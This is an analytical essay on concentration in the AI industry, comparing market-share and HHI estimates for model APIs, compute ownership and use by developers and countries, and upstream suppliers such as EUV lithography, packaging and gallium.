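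Buyer concentration changes who has power over whom. By Emerson's reasoning, a developer depends on a customer that provides a noticeable part of its revenue, which gives that customer leverage to ask for discounts or for notice before an old model is retired. A firm that spends $16 per employee lacks that leverage. The same developer may therefore have to negotiate with the customers behind most of its sales while setting terms for all the others. A large customer whose whole product runs on one model may still need the developer more than the developer needs it. Developers are also exposed because their large customers are similar, so a slump in venture funding would reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at the same time.

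### Has concentration fallen?

Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for model inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over that period, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

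The data behind the series are weak. Du had list prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, 62 historical prices, and a database of about 3,200 models with details such as training cost. None of these sources records sales, and Du acknowledges having to estimate market shares by proxy as a result. Du describes the market at the latest date as moderately concentrated, using the 2010 threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the 2023 guidelines' threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated at every date in the series.

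Menlo Ventures' successive surveys provide a second series. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gave OpenAI 50% of the business market at the end of 2023. For mid-2025, it gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta's Llama 9% and DeepSeek 1%. The table compares Du's estimates with the lowest HHI consistent with each of Menlo's sets of shares.

| Date | Du's estimate | Minimum from Menlo's shares |
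|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | |
| End of 2023 | | 2,500 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | |
| Mid-2025 | | 2,131 |
| Late 2025 | | 2,770 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | |
| September 2026 | | 4,067 |

Both series are consistent with a fall in concentration until about the middle of 2025, as OpenAI lost its early dominance. They differ on who gained, since DeepSeek has 13% in Du's series and 1% in Menlo's mid-2025 survey. After mid-2025, Menlo's index almost doubles. Changes in method may explain part of the increase. The mid-2025 survey had only 150 respondents, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), and Menlo described its results as shares of usage, whereas the later figures are shares of spending. But the two latest figures both measure API spending, and the minimum still rises by about 1,300 points between them. Du's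 series stops in early 2026, which limits its use as evidence that the market is becoming less concentrated.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect concentration to rise. According to Akimitsu's summary, Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models towards concentration. Training a model costs the same whether it serves ten customers or ten million. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest training cost per customer and can afford to spend more on its next model. Economies of scope arise because the same chips, data and researchers can support a chatbot, a programming agent and an API.

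Some of the evidence fits this argument well. Between January and December 2025, the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, but Demirer and colleagues found that nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models had stayed at ten since April. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of business spending on AI from 50% to 69% in the following year. Staying among the leaders is also very expensive. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue, according to 孙.

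Economies of scale explain Google's position less well, since it has as much computing power, data and talent as almost anyone, yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%. Training is also not always prohibitively expensive. Du puts the cost at $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, though such estimates often leave out the experiments that precede the final training run. Economies of scale seem to better explain why few developers reach the frontier than which of them win customers. The number of frontier developers could stay small for years while the market leader keeps changing.

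### Models released, by firm and by country

Another approach is to count the models that each developer releases. Akimitsu does this with a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and reports an index of about 490 across developers in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal firms. An obscure model counts as much as one with a hundred million users, so the index is better evidence of how many organisations can build a model than of who supplies the public. The sample includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025, so the definition of "frontier" must be broad.

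If the same models are grouped by the developer's country, Akimitsu's index for 2026 is 5,539. That figure rests on only 23 models released by July, so one more Chinese or American release would shift the shares noticeably. A comparison within 2025, which had 164 models, is safer. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68, so the index by country was between about 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 were distributed. The index by firm was about 490. Usage is also more concentrated by country than by developer. In July 2026, Chinese models had about 66% of OpenRouter's tokens and American models 33%, for an index of at least 5,445 by country, compared with 1,149 by developer.

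A country index treats all the developers in a country as one firm. That is reasonable for assessing what a government could do by ordering its companies to stop supplying foreigners, but not for studying prices, because developers in the same country, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, compete with each other for customers.

Even for the question about governments, the shares of China and the United States mean different things. The Chinese models on OpenRouter are largely open-weight, so companies elsewhere can host them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on the platform in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and most of the new ones served open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had one, usually the developer. An order from Beijing would therefore affect mainly future models, while an order from Washington to a developer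 of closed models could also cut foreign customers off from current ones.

Customers pay whichever company hosts a model, which may not be its developer. Spending on Chinese open-weight models can therefore go to American hosts such as Fireworks, which helped the American programming company Cursor build on one. Chinese models account for 89% of US businesses' spending on open-weight models, according to 观察者网, which describes this in its headline as money paid to Chinese AI. However, a Chinese developer can have a large share of usage while American hosts receive much of the revenue and can close customers' accounts.

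### AI inside a provider's own products

API data cover only the AI that one company sells to another by the token. When Google runs its Gemini models in its own search engine or office software, it does not buy tokens at a published price. No aggregator handles the requests, and surveys of API buyers do not include them. API data also omit people's use of ChatGPT, which Demirer and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. The 2025 total in Menlo Ventures (2025) similarly excludes AI features built into existing software and the revenue that cloud companies and other hosts earn from running models.

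Google's position varies widely with the measure used. It is a distant third in API sales, with 9% of spending, but its Gemini assistant has a billion monthly users. Google also ranked first in a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68% of them used Google Cloud or Gemini in their working AI systems, compared with 41% for OpenAI. The question combined a cloud service with a family of models, so the 68% overstates the use of Gemini itself.

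Spending data also leave out most individual users. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and close to 100 million paying ones, according to 孙. More than nine in ten of its users therefore add nothing to subscription revenue, but OpenAI can still change the model they use or close their accounts.

This gap is probably growing, because developers increasingly sell finished applications. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual spending on the leading labs' own programming agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while all other programming products reached $10 billion. A programming company that buys a model through an API can often replace it by changing some code. Someone who uses AI inside a search engine or an office suite usually gets the model the product's owner has chosen. API market shares therefore best describe the customers who have the most choice. Use inside a company's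 own products still adds to the computing power the company needs, even when it does not appear in any sales figure.

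## Shares of computing power: who owns it and who uses it

A count of chips includes the AI that companies run inside their own products, which market shares leave out. Every developer also needs computing power, or "compute", to train models, run the experiments that come before training, and answer users' requests. A developer that runs short must do less of one to do more of another. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

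A developer's share of the world's compute depends heavily on whether one counts what it owns or what it uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer but owned almost none of it.

### Counting the world's AI chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate their number from chipmakers' accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and it came to $111 billion between February and October 2025. The researchers use the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among its chip models, then divide each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip. At $25,000 per chip, for example, $1 billion of revenue means 40,000 chips.

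This method can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion. The method gives Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, the average price implied by Huang's figures. Rounding might explain the gap, or the true average price might be nearer $30,000. The chip count could therefore be off by a quarter even for Nvidia, the best-documented chipmaker.

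Estimating the number of other chips takes more guesswork. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Custom processors were about 65% of that, and Google probably bought about 90% of them, so it spent roughly $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, the researchers add up the cost of its parts and assume that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Amazon's Trainium chips, they assume that the roughly 1.3 million in two data centres are about half of the total. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates, which vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's AI chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

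The researchers then convert all these chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. These numbers come from specification sheets, and real performance also depends on other factors, such as memory. The conversion is most accurate for training, as Epoch AI notes, and can mislead about inference. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips account for the difference, companies with the newest chips have a larger share of the world's inference capacity than their share of H100-equivalents suggests.

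Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, with TPUs going to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers, but it has repeatedly told investors that the largest four or five account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of that revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could. The estimates treat Chinese buyers as a single group and leave out smuggled chips.

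Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so the researchers give each one a range. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median result is the headline estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the published range. For chip sales, the top of the range is usually about twice the bottom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Two owners' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owner has more, because the same error can affect both. For example, Epoch AI points out that overestimating Nvidia's total sales inflates both owners' figures.

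A chip may wait weeks or months after Nvidia delivers it before it runs. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Because sales are growing so fast, each extra quarter of delay lowers the operating total by about a fifth of the amount sold.

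### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In its newsletter, it put the share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%, so the increase seems more certain than the level. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, mostly because it has so many TPUs.

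The five companies' combined share sounds more concentrated than the HHI does. If Google has 25% and the other four divide the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

If Microsoft were as large as Google and a third company had nearly all of the other 21%, they would contribute about 1,700. As long as no other owner is larger than the smallest of the five, the HHI for the whole world lies between those two figures, which is below the US threshold of 1,800. This is less reassuring for a developer that needs several hundred thousand chips at once, because few owners outside the five have that many to rent out.

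These ownership figures are also a year old, which is a long time at the current rate of growth. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 40% of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Google may not have bought all of these TPUs, because Anthropic planned to buy large numbers for itself in 2026. It is therefore no longer safe to assign every TPU to Google, as it was for 2025.

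Epoch AI also uses the term "ownership" loosely, without applying a strict legal test. It attributes some data centres to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, even though outside investors are joint owners. Some technology companies have pledged their chips to lenders as collateral. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company that provides them, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have very small ownership shares.

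### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
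| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably operating. Much of the rest ran things like recommendation systems, open-weight models, and image or video generators. If chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about 47%, even though the estimates for the labs at Google and Meta also fall because they depend on the same delay. The five developers' share was therefore probably under half, but not by a wide margin.

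The quality of the evidence varies widely between developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out each calculation. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

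The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. OpenAI is not a neutral source when it describes a rival to investors. The memo gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper to rent.

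For Google DeepMind, the difficulty is to separate the lab from the rest of Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's work takes up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

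Both percentages are informed guesses, so DeepMind's range is very wide, and it may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Meta's total relies on a similar guess, that about half of its chips are used by its AI lab and the other half are mostly used to choose adverts and posts. Epoch AI calls this split "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest because its parent company, SpaceX, has published details of its data centres, though the documentation gives 635,000 and the launch announcement gives 615,000.

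The estimates so far cover only five developers, all American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that these are the developers its researchers know best, and adds that they probably had the most compute in the world.

### The choice of denominator

The same five estimates give very different concentration indices depending on the total used. As shares of the five developers' combined compute, they are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%, which gives an HHI of about 2,220. US agencies would call a market with that index highly concentrated. As shares of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, they are 10.9%, 9.9%, 7.4%, 6.2% and 3.8%, and their squares add up to only about 325.

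The two results differ by the square of the five developers' combined share:

2,220 × 0.383² ≈ 325

A group of firms that accounts for a tenth of a larger total adds a hundredth of the group's internal HHI to the HHI of that total. The 325 is also a minimum, because other users of the world's chips add to the index, and nobody has a full list of them.

The right denominator depends on the question. To estimate how many organisations could train a frontier model, it makes sense to measure each developer's share of the developers' combined computing power, because chips used for other work, such as recommending videos, are not being used to train one. The world total is the better denominator for judging whether the leading labs will leave too few chips for everyone else.

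The index also depends on whether Google and Meta are counted as labs or as whole companies. Google as a whole used about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for its own purposes, including the Gemini models it ran for cloud customers, and Meta as a whole used about 1.8 million, according to Epoch AI's figures. Both totals are above OpenAI's, and using them raises the index from about 325 to about 525. There is a good case for using them in a study of control, because Meta's managers can move chips from advertising to AI research whenever they think it worthwhile. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised the company's AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". There is a commercial limit to how many chips Meta can move, since its recommendation systems help earn the advertising revenue that pays for the chips.

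### When a cloud company runs a developer's model

Another disagreement is over who uses the chips when a cloud company runs another developer's model for customers on its own service. When a business uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Amazon's machines run the model, and either Amazon or Anthropic could plausibly count as the user.

When another company sells access to a developer's models, Epoch AI follows the developer's own accounts in deciding whether to count the chips used to run them. Anthropic pays for these chips and records all of the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them, and they make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them might add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

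The published estimates give OpenAI 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic, but they probably understate the gap because the two totals don't count inference on cloud companies' services in the same way. The ratio would be about 1.6 if neither total included this inference, and could be as high as 1.8 if both did.

One reason to include this compute is that it earns the developer money, just as its other inference does. But the developer may have no say over how the machines are used and cannot switch them to research. That objection seems more important for a study of control, because the cloud company decides whose requests its machines answer. The argument for inclusion has also become weaker for OpenAI, which since a renegotiation in April 2026 has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

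### Renting from rivals

xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee to train its own models, and SpaceX became the owner when it acquired xAI. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In an ownership table they still belong to SpaceX, and in a table of users they now belong to one of its competitors.

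Epoch AI also keeps a list of the largest data centres over time, with separate columns for owner and user. It lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the entries for 2024 and early 2025, more than a year before the lease began. Data centres rarely change owners, but their users can change with a single contract, so figures for use should include a date.

SpaceX could seriously harm Anthropic by taking Colossus 1 back, but it probably could not stop Anthropic from operating. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Amazon added about 200,000 at a single campus in the first half of 2026. Colossus 1 would therefore be at most about a sixth of Anthropic's compute. Amazon and Google each supply much more, so a withdrawal by either would probably be worse. Google, like SpaceX, develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

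Anthropic could harm SpaceX by ending its lease, which is worth $15 billion a year. The harm would be smaller if SpaceX could easily find another tenant, and in 2026 it looked as though it could. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. If those chips are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts in August 2025. SpaceX could also return the chips to its own lab.

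Anthropic's accounts suggest the same shortage. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About $5 billion of that was for short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than similar compute under multi-year agreements. In Emerson's terms, a buyer paying such a premium depends heavily on its suppliers, at least until more chips become available.

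Long contracts reduce this risk but create another kind of dependence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments, which are more than 13 times its annualised revenue. A company with such commitments cannot easily leave its suppliers, even for a better offer. Its suppliers are also at risk, because they are spending money on data centres that only a few customers could fill. The cloud company CoreWeave got 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft.

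Chip counts show how many chips would be at stake in such a dispute, but not who would win. That would depend on the notice periods and penalties in the contracts, and on whether the developer's software would run on another company's chips.

### Could two developers end up using most of the world's compute?

Anthropic and OpenAI together used between 15% and 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its May 2026 article works through a simple scenario in which their share grows. It assumes that they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

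after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

If the two developers were equal in size, their contribution to the HHI for use would rise from 200 to about 3,500 in five years. The HHI for ownership might not change, since they could rent every chip from the same cloud companies as before.

The author calls this a "naïve illustration", and newer data allow a rough check of it. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. World compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute every year, Anthropic's share would double in about 1.6 years and OpenAI's in nearly five. Better chips tend to make compute cheaper, which would shorten these times, but the shortage of 2026 has made it more expensive.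 The direction of the scenario looks right, but its dates could easily be wrong by several years.

The growth also has to slow eventually. Once two developers use most of the world's chips, they can expand only as fast as companies build data centres. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling compute every year from there would mean more than doubling that investment annually, which it thinks would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. The scenario also leaves out competitors. If Google and Meta expand their labs quickly, Anthropic and OpenAI will have less spare compute to take over.

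### Compute by country

How much compute a government has within its reach depends on whether it counts the chips on its territory or the chips its companies own. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. If no other country has more than China, the HHI by territory is between about 5,280 and 5,450, several times the index for individual owners.

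According to Epoch AI, an earlier estimate based on a list of known computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's cluster data, warn that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden. Smuggling also distorts customs records, which would show a smuggled chip in the country where someone last declared it. Still, the undercount of Chinese capacity would have to be enormous to close the gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

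American companies own at least 74% of computing power, counting the five large owners and SpaceX. This is close to the 72% located on American territory, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. American cloud companies own data centres in many other countries, and foreign companies can own chips in the United States.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find that counting by where companies are based and counting by where operations are located can give very different results for smaller countries. They list 137 positions that a country can occupy in the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine of these positions, but operations on Swiss territory are linked to only one. In Vietnam, local companies are linked to one position and operations on the country's territory to four. They caution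 that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

Renting can split control of computing power among three countries. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips are Malaysian by territory, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Malaysia could cut off the electricity, and the US government could order the owner to end the lease. The Chinese government could tell the developer what to do with the chips, but only for as long as the other two governments let the developer use them.

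## Suppliers of clouds, chips and materials

The companies that own the world's AI chips depend on suppliers of their own. Chip designers such as Nvidia rely on other firms for manufacturing, and those firms need specialised machines, memory and refined metals. In August 2026, Akimitsu tried to compare all these inputs on one scale by collecting or calculating an HHI for each layer.

| Layer | What it provides | Largest supplier or suppliers | HHI |
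|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Answers to requests | One developer, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | Rented computers | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Design software | Programs for laying out a chip's circuits | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory that sits beside an AI processor | One company, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into a working unit | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
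| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | Metal for batteries | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Graphite processing | Material for grid batteries | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Metal for lasers, power converters and radio chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on model developers, the least concentrated part of the industry, and that concentration rises steeply upstream. Antitrust authorities can do little about the most concentrated layers, because they cannot break up a foreign state's refineries or create a second maker of EUV machines.

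The indices for packaging, cobalt and graphite add no information beyond the leading supplier's share. Each is that share squared (90² = 8,100, for example), because Akimitsu leaves unnamed suppliers out of the sum. The memory index includes all three suppliers, and shares of 57%, 22% and 21% reproduce it exactly.

### How firm the figures are

Akimitsu gives every figure one of four confidence tiers. A "measured" figure comes from a primary count or an official statistic, and a "derived" figure is calculated from measured ones. A "modeled" figure is a documented estimate with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. A "proxy" substitutes for the quantity of interest, as in the cloud index, which uses companies' revenue in place of their installed computers.

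The model index is also a proxy, so the two lowest figures in the table are both in the weakest tier. Even the top tier, measured figures, is less firm than its name suggests. Akimitsu's example of a measured figure is China's share of gallium production, which comes from the US Geological Survey. But the Survey's own summary, *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), credits the 2024 Chinese production figure to a commercial data company and estimates the 2025 figure from the same source.

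### Does concentration rise steadily upstream?

The low starting figure for models depends on OpenRouter's token counts. Menlo Ventures' spending estimates give models an HHI of about 4,070, close to the figure for memory and far above those for cloud and design software. On those estimates, concentration would fall from models to cloud before rising again.

Cen and colleagues provide a partial check from different data, the publicly reported relationships between companies. They calculated each company's share of these relationships. On the usual scale, their concentration index is 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. This supports Akimitsu's view that hardware is more concentrated than models, though data, which is also upstream of models, is the least concentrated of the three. The figures are low partly because a small contract can count as much as a huge one.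 Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would raise the figures.

The rise is also uneven among the chip layers. Packaging firms join memory to processors, so packaging is downstream of memory, yet its index is almost twice as high. Finished AI processors are further downstream, and one firm supplies about 86% of them, which gives an index of at least 7,396. Five firms make 90% of silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers print chips, and would contribute only 1,620 to the wafer index if they were equal in size.

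Among minerals, the trend reverses, and concentration falls as one moves upstream. Graphite has a concentration index of 8,649 for processing, 6,114 for mining and 1,833 for reserves. For copper the figures are 2,584, 1,206 and 745, so copper mining is about as concentrated as model usage on OpenRouter. Akimitsu uses this pattern to argue that countries built the bottlenecks and could build alternatives, which seems right. But the pattern also means that concentration does not rise steadily up the whole supply chain. It seems to peak in the middle, at packaging, lithography and some kinds of refining.

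The supply of metals outside Akimitsu's tables can be less concentrated. Data centres use indium in optical links and solder, and China accounts for about 70% of indium refining, based on production figures in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Indium* (2026). The resulting HHI is about 5,200, well below the figures for packaging and lithography.

A second problem is that the table counts firms in the upper rows and countries in the mineral rows. If ten Chinese firms of equal size made the gallium, for example, its index would be 9,804 by country but about 980 by firm, which is lower than the index for models. The next table instead groups firms by home country wherever the shares allow it.

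| Layer | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 1,149 | at least 5,445 |
| Cloud | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,700 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gallium | unknown | 9,804 |

Lithography's index is almost nine times that of models when measured by firm. When measured by country, the highest index is only about two and a half times the lowest, and every layer is far above the US threshold of 1,800. Upstream layers still tend to have higher figures, but much of the contrast between competitive models and monopolised materials comes from switching between firms and countries partway down the table.

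Electricity has no index, although it may limit AI more than some of the concentrated layers. A typical new US power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. No dominant seller causes the delay, so market shares would not reveal it.

### Price and absence

How much harm a dominant supplier can do also depends on how much its product contributes to the buyer's costs. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C, and Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics:

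∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning a very large AI data centre. If servers became 10% more expensive, the data centre would cost about 6% more. If an input is only 0.1% of the cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by about 0.1%.

As θ approaches zero, the price of the input stops mattering, but the buyer still needs it. A manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make a part that requires it, however cheap gallium is. Akimitsu therefore argues that the main danger with such inputs is being unable to get them. The supplier of 86% of AI processors, by contrast, could do serious harm by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

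Gallium, for example, costs American manufacturers very little. According to Schnebele, they used about 19,000 kilograms in 2025, and imports cost an average of $580 per kilogram. At that price, the total was about $11 million, so even a tenfold price rise would add only about $100 million.

Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, modelled what would happen if China stopped all its gallium exports for a year. Using estimates of how supply and demand respond to price, they found that the price in the rest of the world would rise to more than two and a half times its earlier level and the available quantity would fall by 39.5%. They then fed these changes into a model of 405 US industries that buy from one another. US GDP would fall by $3.1 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion, and semiconductor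 manufacturers would account for nearly half of the loss. Higher prices would cause 6.1% of the loss, or about $190 million, and the gallium shortage would cause the rest.

This fits the cost-share argument, but the result follows partly from the model's assumption that industries can use less gallium only by producing less, so a shortage always reduces output. In practice, some manufacturers would find substitutes or use the metal more sparingly. The total loss is also small, about 0.013% of US GDP, though a serious delay for one kind of AI hardware could go unnoticed in a national total.

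The formula is also partly reassuring for chipmakers, because a company barely affected by the price of gallium can outbid buyers who are more sensitive to it. In a partial shortage, makers of cheap lamps would probably give up their gallium long before makers of expensive data-centre equipment did. Chipmakers face greater danger from a complete cut-off or an embargo aimed at particular buyers.

### China's gallium ban

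China has tried an embargo of this kind. It began requiring export licences for gallium in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. The ban lasted until November 2025, but Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms. The average price rose by about 30% and reported consumption hardly changed. But imports of gallium arsenide wafers, a more finished product, fell by about a quarter.

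The metal probably came through other countries. Canada, Japan and Germany supplied two-thirds of US gallium imports between 2021 and 2024, while China supplied only 18% directly. Since China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, some of what the other three sold was probably Chinese metal they had refined further, and some may have come from recycled scrap. An embargo on one country is less effective when its neighbours and allies can resell the product to it. To prevent this, China would have to restrict sales to those countries too, at a cost to its own exporters. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026), published in June, shows that China can halt sales to an important intermediary.

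China can still reinstate its suspended ban on exporting dual-use items to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short extensions let China keep the threat of a wider ban while it continues to sell to American buyers.

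### What a sole supplier can control

If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, every AI model in service would keep running, and chipmakers would keep printing chips on the machines they already have, at least while they could maintain them. The harm would come later, as chipmakers failed to expand. ASML's index of 10,000 doesn't reflect this delay, so it makes the company look more powerful than any AI developer.

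Even if no new AI chips were supplied for a year, the world would still have nearly all the computing capacity it has now, though only about 38% of what it would have had at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. By contrast, a host that closes a customer's account can stop that customer's AI the same day.

ASML has control over future capacity, but it also has no say in what a model may answer or who may use it. In practice, the most useful form of that control is probably deciding which customers to serve first. When packaging is scarce, for example, TSMC's choice between Nvidia's orders and those for Google's chips affects which developers can grow. Suppliers depend on their customers too. Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge chip production, so ASML would lose much of its market for EUV machines if it refused to sell there.

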